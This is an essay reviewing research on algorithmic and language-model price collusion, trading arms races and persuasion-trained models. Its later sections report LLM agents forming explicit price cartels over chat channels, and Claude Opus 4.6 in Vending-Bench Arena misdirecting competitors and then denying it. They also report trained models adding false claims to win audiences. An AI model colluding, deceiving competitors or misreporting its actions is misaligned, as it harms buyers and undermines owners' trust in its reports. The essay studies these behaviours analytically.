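Slow learning can delay competition as well as collusion, so it does not necessarily protect buyers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tests seven standard learning algorithms on identical products. Most of them, including the widely used reinforcement learner PPO, end up pricing close to cost, but learners that observe only their own profits need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there. One algorithm, UCB, stayed near the highest allowed price when it played against a copy of itself. When the products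 differ, PPO also moves towards the one-shot equilibrium.

### High prices without punishment

Sellers without any memory of each other's prices can also get stuck at a high price. Suppose the agents for the two map shops from the start each store one estimate of the day's takings at £2 and another at £4. At first both happen to post £2, so each records £100 for that price. Later both happen to post £4, and each records £160. From then on, both post £4 because 160 is more than 100. Either shop could now take £200 by posting £2 while the other stays at £4, but neither agent tries it, so the old estimate never changes.

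Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, tested a remedy on learners that give no weight to future rounds. After every round, the learners updated their estimates for all prices, including those they had not charged, which economists call synchronous learning. According to a summary by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, this brought prices down to the competitive level. In the map example, each agent would use its rival's £4 price to calculate that £2 would have earned £200, and would switch to £2.

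Such information made trips longer for the Q-learners on Braess's network. In both settings it moves the agents towards the single-round equilibrium, but here the sellers lose and the buyers gain.

*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) attributes seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration. Hansen and co-authors obtained high prices from algorithms that could not punish rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* reports that prices became competitive in one set of simulations when the sellers' random choices were biased towards low prices.

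Calvano and colleagues introduced the forced price cut to rule out this kind of explanation, but critics later questioned the test itself. Den Boer and co-authors (2022) showed that two pricing rules can produce the whole pattern, including a price war, a return to high prices and a loss for the seller that cut, even though the rules are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. They concluded that a proper test would have to check every possible deviation, and they ran such a test for a market with only two prices. Epivent and Lambin forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it, and a price war still followed. Such a response could be part of an equilibrium, but they know of no human cartel that punishes a member for charging more.

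In 2023 Calvano and colleagues replied that high prices can result either from collusion that rests on incentives or from a failure to learn. They attributed their own Q-learners' prices to collusion, because the learners respond to price cuts and earn lower profits when they give less weight to the future.

### An audit with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of learners in the same market, froze their pricing rules, and confirmed the original observations. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and in 98% of pairs they returned there after a forced price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

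Other tests on the same pairs gave little sign of punishment. When the researchers forced one seller up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point from all 225 situations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. This is weak evidence that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation, because prices also returned in 70% of trials with tables of random numbers, though more slowly. Calvano and colleagues had drawn that conclusion from almost the same result in 92% of their runs.

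The researchers then replaced one seller with a program that followed a grim trigger strategy, charging a high price until the other seller undercut it and then never returning to that price. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained sellers had undercut the program.

They also calculated the most profitable response to each seller's frozen rule. On average, it earned 17.5% more than that seller's partner was earning. This is compatible with the loss from a forced price cut, because after the cut the seller returns to its own rule, which performs poorly in situations it has rarely visited. A seller that planned its prices throughout the price war could gain overall.

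The 17.5% figure is harder to reconcile with the average shortfall of 0.2% in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original test changed one price at a time and assumed the seller would then return to its usual rule. But Calvano and colleagues describe their test as a comparison with the optimal strategy. If that description is accurate, the results conflict, and differences in training may be the reason. The new pairs trained for a fixed 2 million rounds, with a fresh start every 10,000. In pairs that trained until they met the original stopping rule, the available gain was 10.4%, but there were only five such pairs, too few to settle the matter.

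Training time also affects the evidence on parameters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 100 prices instead of 15, the average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But a table for 100 prices has a million entries, so 2 million rounds update each entry only about twice on average. Calvano and colleagues, who let the sellers continue until they settled, still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices.

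Whether an owner can gain by replacing its seller's algorithm depends on why prices are high. If the algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts, no owner gains by switching alone, just as no driver on Braess's network gains by changing routes alone. If prices are high because the algorithms never tried more profitable options, an owner could gain from a better algorithm, at least until the rival adapted, and competition between algorithms might then bring prices down.

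The dispute was still open in 2026. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a study of sellers that run on language models, lists coordination and poor exploration as competing explanations for the Q-learning results. The critics do not deny that the prices are high. Their evidence against punishment is strongest for Q-learners with small tables, and it does not settle whether the faster algorithms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* punish each other.

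### German petrol stations

Firms seldom disclose how they set prices, so pricing software is hard to study in real markets. Germany requires petrol stations to report their price changes, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to look for the software's effects.

They first had to work out which stations had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary of the study. For each station, the team tracked how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil costs and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each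 other, they classified the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough, because a station might adopt the software when its market was already changing. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. A station is more likely to adopt if its brand helps with the cost, whatever is happening on its own street. On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. (The margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale price, so a station earning 8 cents a litre would go to a little over 9.)

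The software's effect was much stronger for stations that had local competitors. If it only helped stations to predict demand, it should have helped those without competitors as well. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

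The increase came after a delay. econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), a blog post about an early draft, reports that the researchers suspected the algorithms took about a year to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts the delay at a couple of years and notes that a study of human sellers found a similar one. The delay could therefore reflect software learning, or managers gradually noticing that their rivals had stopped undercutting them.

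A year contains only about 105,000 five-minute rounds, too few for a Q-learner like those in the simulations to finish learning from scratch. The commercial software trains on past prices and sales before it sets any prices, so it has less left to learn. Nobody outside the software companies knows exactly what it does after that.

In markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of their own. Their reaction to price increases did not change. This looks more like ordinary punishment than the behaviour of the simulated Q-learners, which also started price wars after increases. But a simple rule to match any cut at once would have the same effect without any learning. A station has almost nothing to gain from a cut that its rivals match within minutes.

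The price data do not show which of these explanations is right. They do not identify the software at any station, so competing stations may have bought it from the same supplier, which could then have coordinated their prices. The estimates also assume that a brand's push for adoption affected margins only through the software. If headquarters also told its stations to price less aggressively at the same time, the estimates would attribute some of that effect to the algorithms. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms. They propose that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software in use, which would at least show whether competing stations run the same program.

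## Language models as pricing agents

A Q-learner starts with no information about prices and needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets, and it often settles on a price within a few dozen rounds. Its owner can instruct it in a paragraph of plain English. Researchers usually have the model write a short plan with each price, so they can also read its stated strategy.

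### GPT-4 and the price war that never came

Most later experiments copy a design from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price about 1.92. In each round, an agent read its notes and a table of recent results, set a price and updated the notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination, and the agents could not communicate.

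Prices and profits soon rose above the competitive level. Phrases in the prompt that look harmless affected how far they rose. For example, prices were lower, but still above that level, when the prompt reminded the agents that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reconstructed the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found prices close to the joint monopoly level.

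The agents' notes suggested a concern that a price cut would start a price war. Fish and colleagues tested whether this concern affected prices by inserting it into the agents' text, and concluded that it was a contributing factor.

A Q-learner can learn to avoid retaliation only by experiencing it, but a language model may already predict retaliation from descriptions of price wars in its training data. The language model may therefore keep its price high even against a rival that would never retaliate.

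### Four sellers and four models

Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and ran them on the cheapest models of four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. He set reasoning to the lowest level each provider allows. The agents saw the previous 20 rounds, including everyone's prices, and received a shortened version of one of the GPT-4 prompts. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds of each run. With four sellers, the competitive price (a profit gain of 0) is 1.33 and the monopoly price (a profit gain of 1) is 2.05.

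| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because they charged too much. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers stop buying. Both buyers and sellers were worse off than under a monopoly. A low profit gain can therefore result from either competition or overpricing, so Lee reports prices alongside it.

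Gemini had a milder form of the same problem. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price settled there. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But each seller earned only about 0.03 a round. If one agent alone had cut its price to 1.80, it would have earned about 0.54 in that round, and each would have earned 0.08 a round even in a permanent price war at the competitive level.

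Most runs without GPT ended better for the sellers, but there is little evidence that fear of punishment deterred undercutting. Claude agents always opened at a high price of 2.50. Prices then fell quickly, and by about round 30 the Gemini and Claude agents had nearly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent did so only 18% of the time. The price at which the agents stopped became the market price, and an agent that undercut it would usually have gone unpunished.

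The words in the agents' notes did not reliably indicate how competitive a market was either. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and collusion in 34%, more than any other model, although all-DeepSeek markets were fairly competitive. GPT agents almost never mentioned collusion but charged the highest prices. Searching the notes for suspicious words would therefore have flagged the wrong markets. These findings do not contradict the GPT-4 result, which concerns how a worry affects one model's prices.

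### Which model an owner would choose

Averaged over all of Lee's markets, mixing models made no significant difference to collusion, although one might expect sellers that run on different models to find it harder to settle on a high price. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than the average of the two corresponding single-model markets, and markets that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to be less collusive. None of the seven mixtures differed reliably from that average once Lee corrected his main test for the number of comparisons, though the market with one seller of each model did differ significantly in a second test.

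The profits in a mixed market went mostly to the sellers that followed. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Those six cents gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87 and left Gemini with 0.59. Gemini kept the price up and rarely answered an undercut, so its rivals could stay just below it. Economists know this pattern from price leadership among human firms, where the leader loses sales to followers that price slightly lower. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (With one seller of each, Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

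Lee's averages can also be used to work out which model a self-interested owner would pick. Suppose two firms each own two of the four shops and each use a single model in both of their shops. The table gives the profit gain of a firm's own shops. It omits GPT because a firm using it would earn less than with any of the other three models, whichever model its rival used.

| Own model | Rival uses Gemini | Rival uses Claude | Rival uses DeepSeek |
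|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

A firm's most profitable choice is Claude if its rival runs Gemini, and Gemini if its rival runs Claude or DeepSeek. The only pure equilibrium is therefore for one firm to run Gemini and the other Claude, which is the most collusive market in the experiment. Buyers there are about as badly off as under a monopoly. The averages are noisy, and DeepSeek may be the best reply to Gemini, but buyers would still pay 1.82 in a market with those two models. Real firms would also have to discover these figures, and Lee expects the ranking of models to change within months. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that prices would fall if firms chose the most profitable model.

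### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Real sellers differ in more than their choice of model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

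Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts settled at a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. When the discount factor was zero, so that only the current round counted, both agents settled at the competitive price. Pairing one agent of each kind gave a price of 1.62. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect among agents running Gemini Pro that bid for network capacity. These agents moved to the one-shot equilibrium when the prompt told them to consider only the current round.

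Unequal data had a larger effect. When one seller could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own results, the average price fell to about 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall from the theory of repeated games. Suppose a seller earns C per round by colluding, D in a round when it undercuts, and N per round once a price war has started. If its rival notices an undercut with probability ρ, colluding pays when

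δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ·(C − N)).

In this market, D, C and N are about 0.412, 0.337 and 0.223. With these values, δ must be at least 0.40 if the rival always notices, which is the earlier threshold, and at least 0.87 if it notices one time in ten.

The agents' discount factor of 0.95 is higher than both, so collusion at the monopoly price remains worthwhile as long as the rival notices at least about one undercut in 29. A seller that cannot see prices can still see its sales, which would roughly halve if its rival went from the monopoly price to 1.60. The incentive to collude therefore probably remained. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without price data picked 1.60 and stayed there. The other agent tested higher prices, got no response, and then undercut its rival at 1.55.

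Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. Keppo and colleagues compare all their prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table therefore uses benchmarks calculated for each number of sellers from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
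| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two. Five sellers never settled, and their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round. Five sellers are about 15% above the competitive level on this comparison, but only 3% above it on the original one.

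Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five runs each, and report that the main findings hold. They do hold for prices, since two patient agents settled at 2.31, and the price was lower when one agent was impatient (2.00) or the two had unequal data (2.09). But all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged 2.31, each would earn 0.239 a round, barely more than the competitive 0.223. At 2.00 each would earn 0.333, almost the full monopoly profit of 0.337. So for GPT-5-mini, the differences between agents lowered the price but probably raised the sellers' profits. The impatient pairs priced too low, at 1.05, where each seller earns about a tenth of its one-shot equilibrium profit.

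### What the agent gets to see

An owner also decides how the model receives market data and how often it acts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two kinds of set-up for the same Gemini model. The test market had two sellers of identical goods. The sellers' cost was 0.10, and buyers would pay up to 0.36 and always chose the cheaper seller.

In one deployment, the agent read the raw record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and posted a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices so high that buyers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In the other deployment, the agent read a summary of how each price had performed for it, and did not see the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it stated a probability for each of 21 prices, and a program drew the actual prices from that distribution. Two of these agents left buyers with 95%. (One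 passage of the study describes the competitive deployments as letting agents see rivals' prices, but in these experiments they could not.)

To find out which change mattered, the researchers returned to the market with differentiated products and changed the first deployment piece by piece, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup over the competitive price, and so did summarising the history. With all the changes in place, the price was only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

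The agents' notes changed in the same way. With raw histories and visible rival prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, for instance considering how to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in 3% to 6%, and the rest of the notes were mostly about which prices had sold well. This fits the price-war explanation, because an agent looking at a list of its own successful prices has less reason to think about retaliation.

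An owner might choose the more competitive deployment out of self-interest. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned about 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds because it adapted faster and undercut them. It also did well against the deployment that keeps prices high. In one run, an agent that saw raw histories competed with one that saw summaries and chose anew each round, and that in this run could also see rival prices. The first agent held its price at the 0.36 ceiling. The second priced one step lower a third of the time and earned 66% of the profit, much as DeepSeek did against Gemini in Lee's markets.

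In a second run, the undercutting agent could not see its rival's price. The average market price fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and its share rose to 71%. Each of these mixed markets ran only once, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the results suggest that hiding rivals' prices does not guarantee competition.

### Where the experiments disagree

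Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers often break collusion, while Lee finds that mixing models makes little difference on average. *Institutional AI* (2026), which Lee summarises, supports his finding. It tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market where two sellers choose quantities, and sellers running models from different providers colluded about as much as sellers running the same model.

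Much of this conflict comes from two meanings of "different". Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by giving copies of one model different goals or data, whereas Lee gave different models the same goal and data. When Keppo and colleagues also varied only the model, pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price hardly changed (1.78 instead of 1.80), though the agents took more than twice as long to reach it.

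Their other test of dissimilar sellers paired a language model with a trained Q-learner. Prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level and never settled. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. That may be right, but Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their profit gain when they met an unfamiliar Q-learner, and 1,000 rounds gives a Q-learner very little time to adapt.

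The evidence on the number of sellers is harder to reconcile. Four DeepSeek-R1 agents got 42% of the way to the monopoly price, but four Claude agents got 80% of the way in Lee's experiment. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, a single run with four Gemini agents ended at the ceiling. The experiments differ in the model, how much it reasons before answering (Lee's agents hardly did), the length of the history and the wording of the prompt. Nobody has varied the number of sellers and these choices together. Until somebody does, a rule such as "five sellers are enough" is reliable only for the model it was tested on.

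Reasoning could have an effect in either direction. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, two agents that did not reason split the profit equally at the ceiling price. With medium reasoning, the price was almost as high, but one agent took 96% of the profit. Each result again comes from a single run.

### When the agents can talk

The sellers described above could not send each other messages. Anthropic compared agents with and without a private channel in a pricing game for three to eight sellers. Each seller paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. With the channel, one agent warned in round 1 that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to divide up the market. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

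Even without a communication channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical products and costs also charge identical prices, as the two map shops do at £2. Knowing how far the matched price was above 10 would settle whether the agents colluded, but Anthropic does not report it.

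An agreement on minimum prices differs from tacit collusion, even if buyers pay the same. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and here the agents wrote one down. Agents seem to make such agreements with little prompting. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which each agent was told only to maximise its cumulative profit and had access to a chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed to another that they "set all asks at 63 next cycle", the highest price the buyers would accept.

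In Vending-Bench Arena, built by Andon Labs, each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location as its competitors' machines, buying stock from suppliers and setting prices over many months. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there in early 2026, and congratulated itself on its successful coordination when bottled water went up to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied months later that it had done so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short.

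Opus 4.6 was a very good agent by the usual measure, the final balance. In the version of the test without competitors, it turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, did worse partly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid one that had gone out of business. When a benchmark scores only the final balance, an agent can do better by being suspicious of others or by deceiving them.

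### Whether a cartel serves the owner

Opus 4.6 did what the vending machine's owner wanted if the owner wanted only the largest possible balance. Most owners also want to avoid legal trouble. Suppose the two map shops' agents agree by message to charge £4, and each shop earns £60 more per day as a result. If the agreement also exposes each shop to a 1% chance each day of a £10,000 fine, the fines cost it £100 a day on average, which is more than it gains. An owner who understood this would tell the agent to stop. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this is a control problem, because the agent's objective leaves out a cost that its principal has to bear.

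With a fine of £1,000, the expected cost is £10 a day and the cartel is profitable. An owner who cares only about money has no reason to object, and the agent is loyal in the same sense as an employee who fixes prices for the firm. Most owners would probably still object, because they would rather not break the law. But the instruction "maximise profit at all costs" does not convey that, and it gives an agent that takes it literally permission to break the law, which the agent should not have.

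An agent that lies to competitors about what it did might also lie to its owner. Tangermann reports no case of this in the Arena, and the model may have treated the whole exercise as a game. He quotes Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, who says that recent models have a good grasp of their situation. Even so, the owner would have less reason to believe the agent's reports.

An owner has no such reason to worry about tacit collusion. The four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment followed their instructions, sent no messages and told no lies, so making them more obedient or more honest would not lower their prices. They earned their owners 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, at the buyers' expense.

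Sometimes the owner directly asks for the high price or the low bid. Yao and colleagues gave agents that were bidding for network capacity a prompt that recommended low bids, suggested a way to signal cooperation and told them to punish a rival that took advantage. The agents complied, and the paper describes the result as close to the social optimum. If two users each value the full capacity at 2 and split it equally, each bids 0.5 at the one-shot equilibrium and keeps 0.5 after paying. When both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9. The capacity is worth 2 in both cases, so the users' combined gain of 0.8 comes entirely from the network operator's revenue, which falls from 1 to 0.2.

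## Arms races in trading, persuasion and shared computers

An arms race wastes money, whereas low bids for network capacity only shift it from the operator to the users. In an arms race, competitors spend money or effort that improves their position only relative to each other. If they all spent half as much, each would be just as likely to win, and all of them would save money.

### A contest for one prize

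Suppose n players compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Each decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Losers don't get their money back. A player that spends x while the others together spend R has an expected profit of

V · x/(x + R) − x.

Spending another pound raises its expected winnings by about V · R/(x + R)² pounds, so the player should keep spending until this figure falls to 1. At equilibrium all the players spend the same amount, which means R = (n − 1)·x. Solving for x gives

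x = (n − 1)V/n² for each player, and (n − 1)V/n in total.

For a prize of £100, the amounts are as follows.

| Players | Each spends | Total spent | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £25 | £50 | £25 |
| 3 | £22.22 | £66.67 | £11.11 |
| 10 | £9 | £90 | £1 |

Two players together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. If two players agreed to spend only £1 each, each would expect a profit of £49. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could spend £9, win 90% of the time and expect a profit of £81.

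If the players spent nothing and drew lots, they would have V between them, but at equilibrium they have only V/n. Counting only the players, the price of anarchy is therefore 1/n, which is a half for two players and a tenth for ten. Every player in the contest pays and the money is lost, whereas in a first-price auction only the winner pays and the money goes to the platform.

The waste can be even greater if the biggest spender always wins. Two players then have no pure equilibrium, because the loser would always prefer either to spend slightly more than the winner or to spend nothing. They do have a mixed equilibrium, in which each picks an amount at random between zero and V. A player that spends x wins with probability x/V, so its expected winnings are x, the amount it spent. No amount in that range does better than any other, and on average the two players together spend V, the full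 value of the prize.

All of this assumes that the spending benefits no one else. When sellers compete by improving their products, buyers benefit from the spending, so the formula overstates the loss.

### Racing for a stale price

Trading firms compete in such contests all day, using programs that react much faster than people can. Most exchanges trade continuously, processing messages one at a time in order of arrival. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this rule for the race to be fastest.

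Suppose a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and public news then raises the value of a share to £10.05. The offer is now stale, and whoever accepts it first gains 4p a share, or £40. The seller tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to accept it. Even if the seller sees the news at the same moment as nine rivals and all ten react equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, and the seller loses £40 the other nine times.

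Firms that post offers cover these losses by leaving a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Any one firm can win more often by becoming faster, but if all ten become twice as fast, each still wins one race in ten.

Getting faster doesn't use up the opportunities either. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a 2015 slide deck, reports that the prices of related securities stop moving together when measured over very short intervals, so one price is regularly out of date after another has moved. According to the slides, the profits from these gaps looked roughly constant even as firms competed for them. In terms of the contest, firms kept spending more while V stayed roughly the same.

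Ordinary market data make these races hard to measure because they record the trade that succeeded but not the attempts that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the messages that firms sent to the exchange, including the failed ones. For each company in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, they found about one race per minute, or roughly 500 per trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20% of trading volume.

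The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). But races are so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. They estimate that racing acts like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They also estimate that a market design without racing would lower the cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%.

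The $5 billion is the prize, and the firms could spend more or less than that on the race. Six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses. If six equal firms competed for the whole sum under the contest formula, they would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. If the fastest firm always won, the six could spend all of it. Actual spending would be hard to separate from other costs, since a firm can use the same fast connections for trades that involve no race.

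### Trading ten times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at once at a single price where supply equals demand.

In the example, the seller would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, several firms would want the 1,000 shares, and none could get them simply by arriving first. They would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.05. The seller would receive that price and so lose almost nothing.

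Being slightly faster would still help a firm if news came just before the end of an interval. But an advantage of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second, which happens one time in 10,000. Even then, the firm would face the same competition on price unless it was the only one fast enough. Firms would therefore have little reason to pay for such small improvements in speed.

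Budish and colleagues also told the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, that batching would make markets more stable. They wrote that continuous trading is designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, while batching allows for the limits of real ones. They expected batching to deepen markets and reduce the risk of brief crashes.

One objection to batching is the delay. Investors won't notice an average wait of a twentieth of a second, but a firm that buys in one market to offset a sale in another won't know until the auction whether it got the shares, and the price in the other market may move in the meantime. A firm that learns something a full second before its rivals can also still profit from stale offers, because batching removes only the value of tiny differences in speed.

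The exchanges' own interests may be a bigger obstacle. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that switched to batches would make the speed it sells less valuable. Customers who want to trade immediately might also move to exchanges that still let them. Investors would gain from the change, but £5 on every £100,000 gives few of them much reason to campaign for it.

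### Training models to win an audience

Sellers, election candidates and publishers compete for a limited audience, and developers can train language models to win it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what else such training changes. (A 2014 essay by Scott Alexander used the name Moloch for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

El and Zou began with real product descriptions, biographies of political candidates and news articles. A model turned each one into two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personas, who each commented on the two versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of these simulated people chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict their comments.

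They did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on 1,024 items per task and testing on another 1,024. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained original, so a win rate of 50% is a tie. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. These were the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate | Share of messages flagged as misleading, before training | After training |
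|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

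The false claims were typically small. One product description did not say what a watch case was made of, but a trained model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material". In a post about a bombing, a model changed the article's figure of at least 78 dead to 80. El and Zou report that the models made such claims even though they had been told to stay truthful. A seller who wanted honest pitches would therefore have a control problem, although the seller would have caused it by rewarding the model only for sales.

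The trade-off was less consistent than it appears in the abstract, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts on the same task became more popular and less misleading.

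Most of the gain in sales cannot have come from the flagged claims. Llama's trained version beat a 50% tie by 5.9 percentage points, and the checker flagged 2.6% of its pitches. Even if the flagged pitches had won every vote, they would have contributed only 2.6% × 50, or 1.3 points, so at least 4.6 points came from pitches that the checker accepted. A seller could therefore discard the flagged pitches and keep most of the advantage, though the checker may have missed many false ones. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media. The method sets no useful limit for populist rhetoric, which was common enough to account for the whole gain in votes.

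Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional customers, so part of the increase in misleading claims may be a side effect of training a model on its own writing. The main results compare the trained models only with the originals and with each other. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen samples of its own writing would help separate this side effect from the audience's influence.

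The gains have been only partly tested outside the simulation. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and people preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They did not run such a test for elections or social media, where simulated voters or readers may predict real people's reactions less well. Both models were also far smaller than the ones companies now use for marketing.

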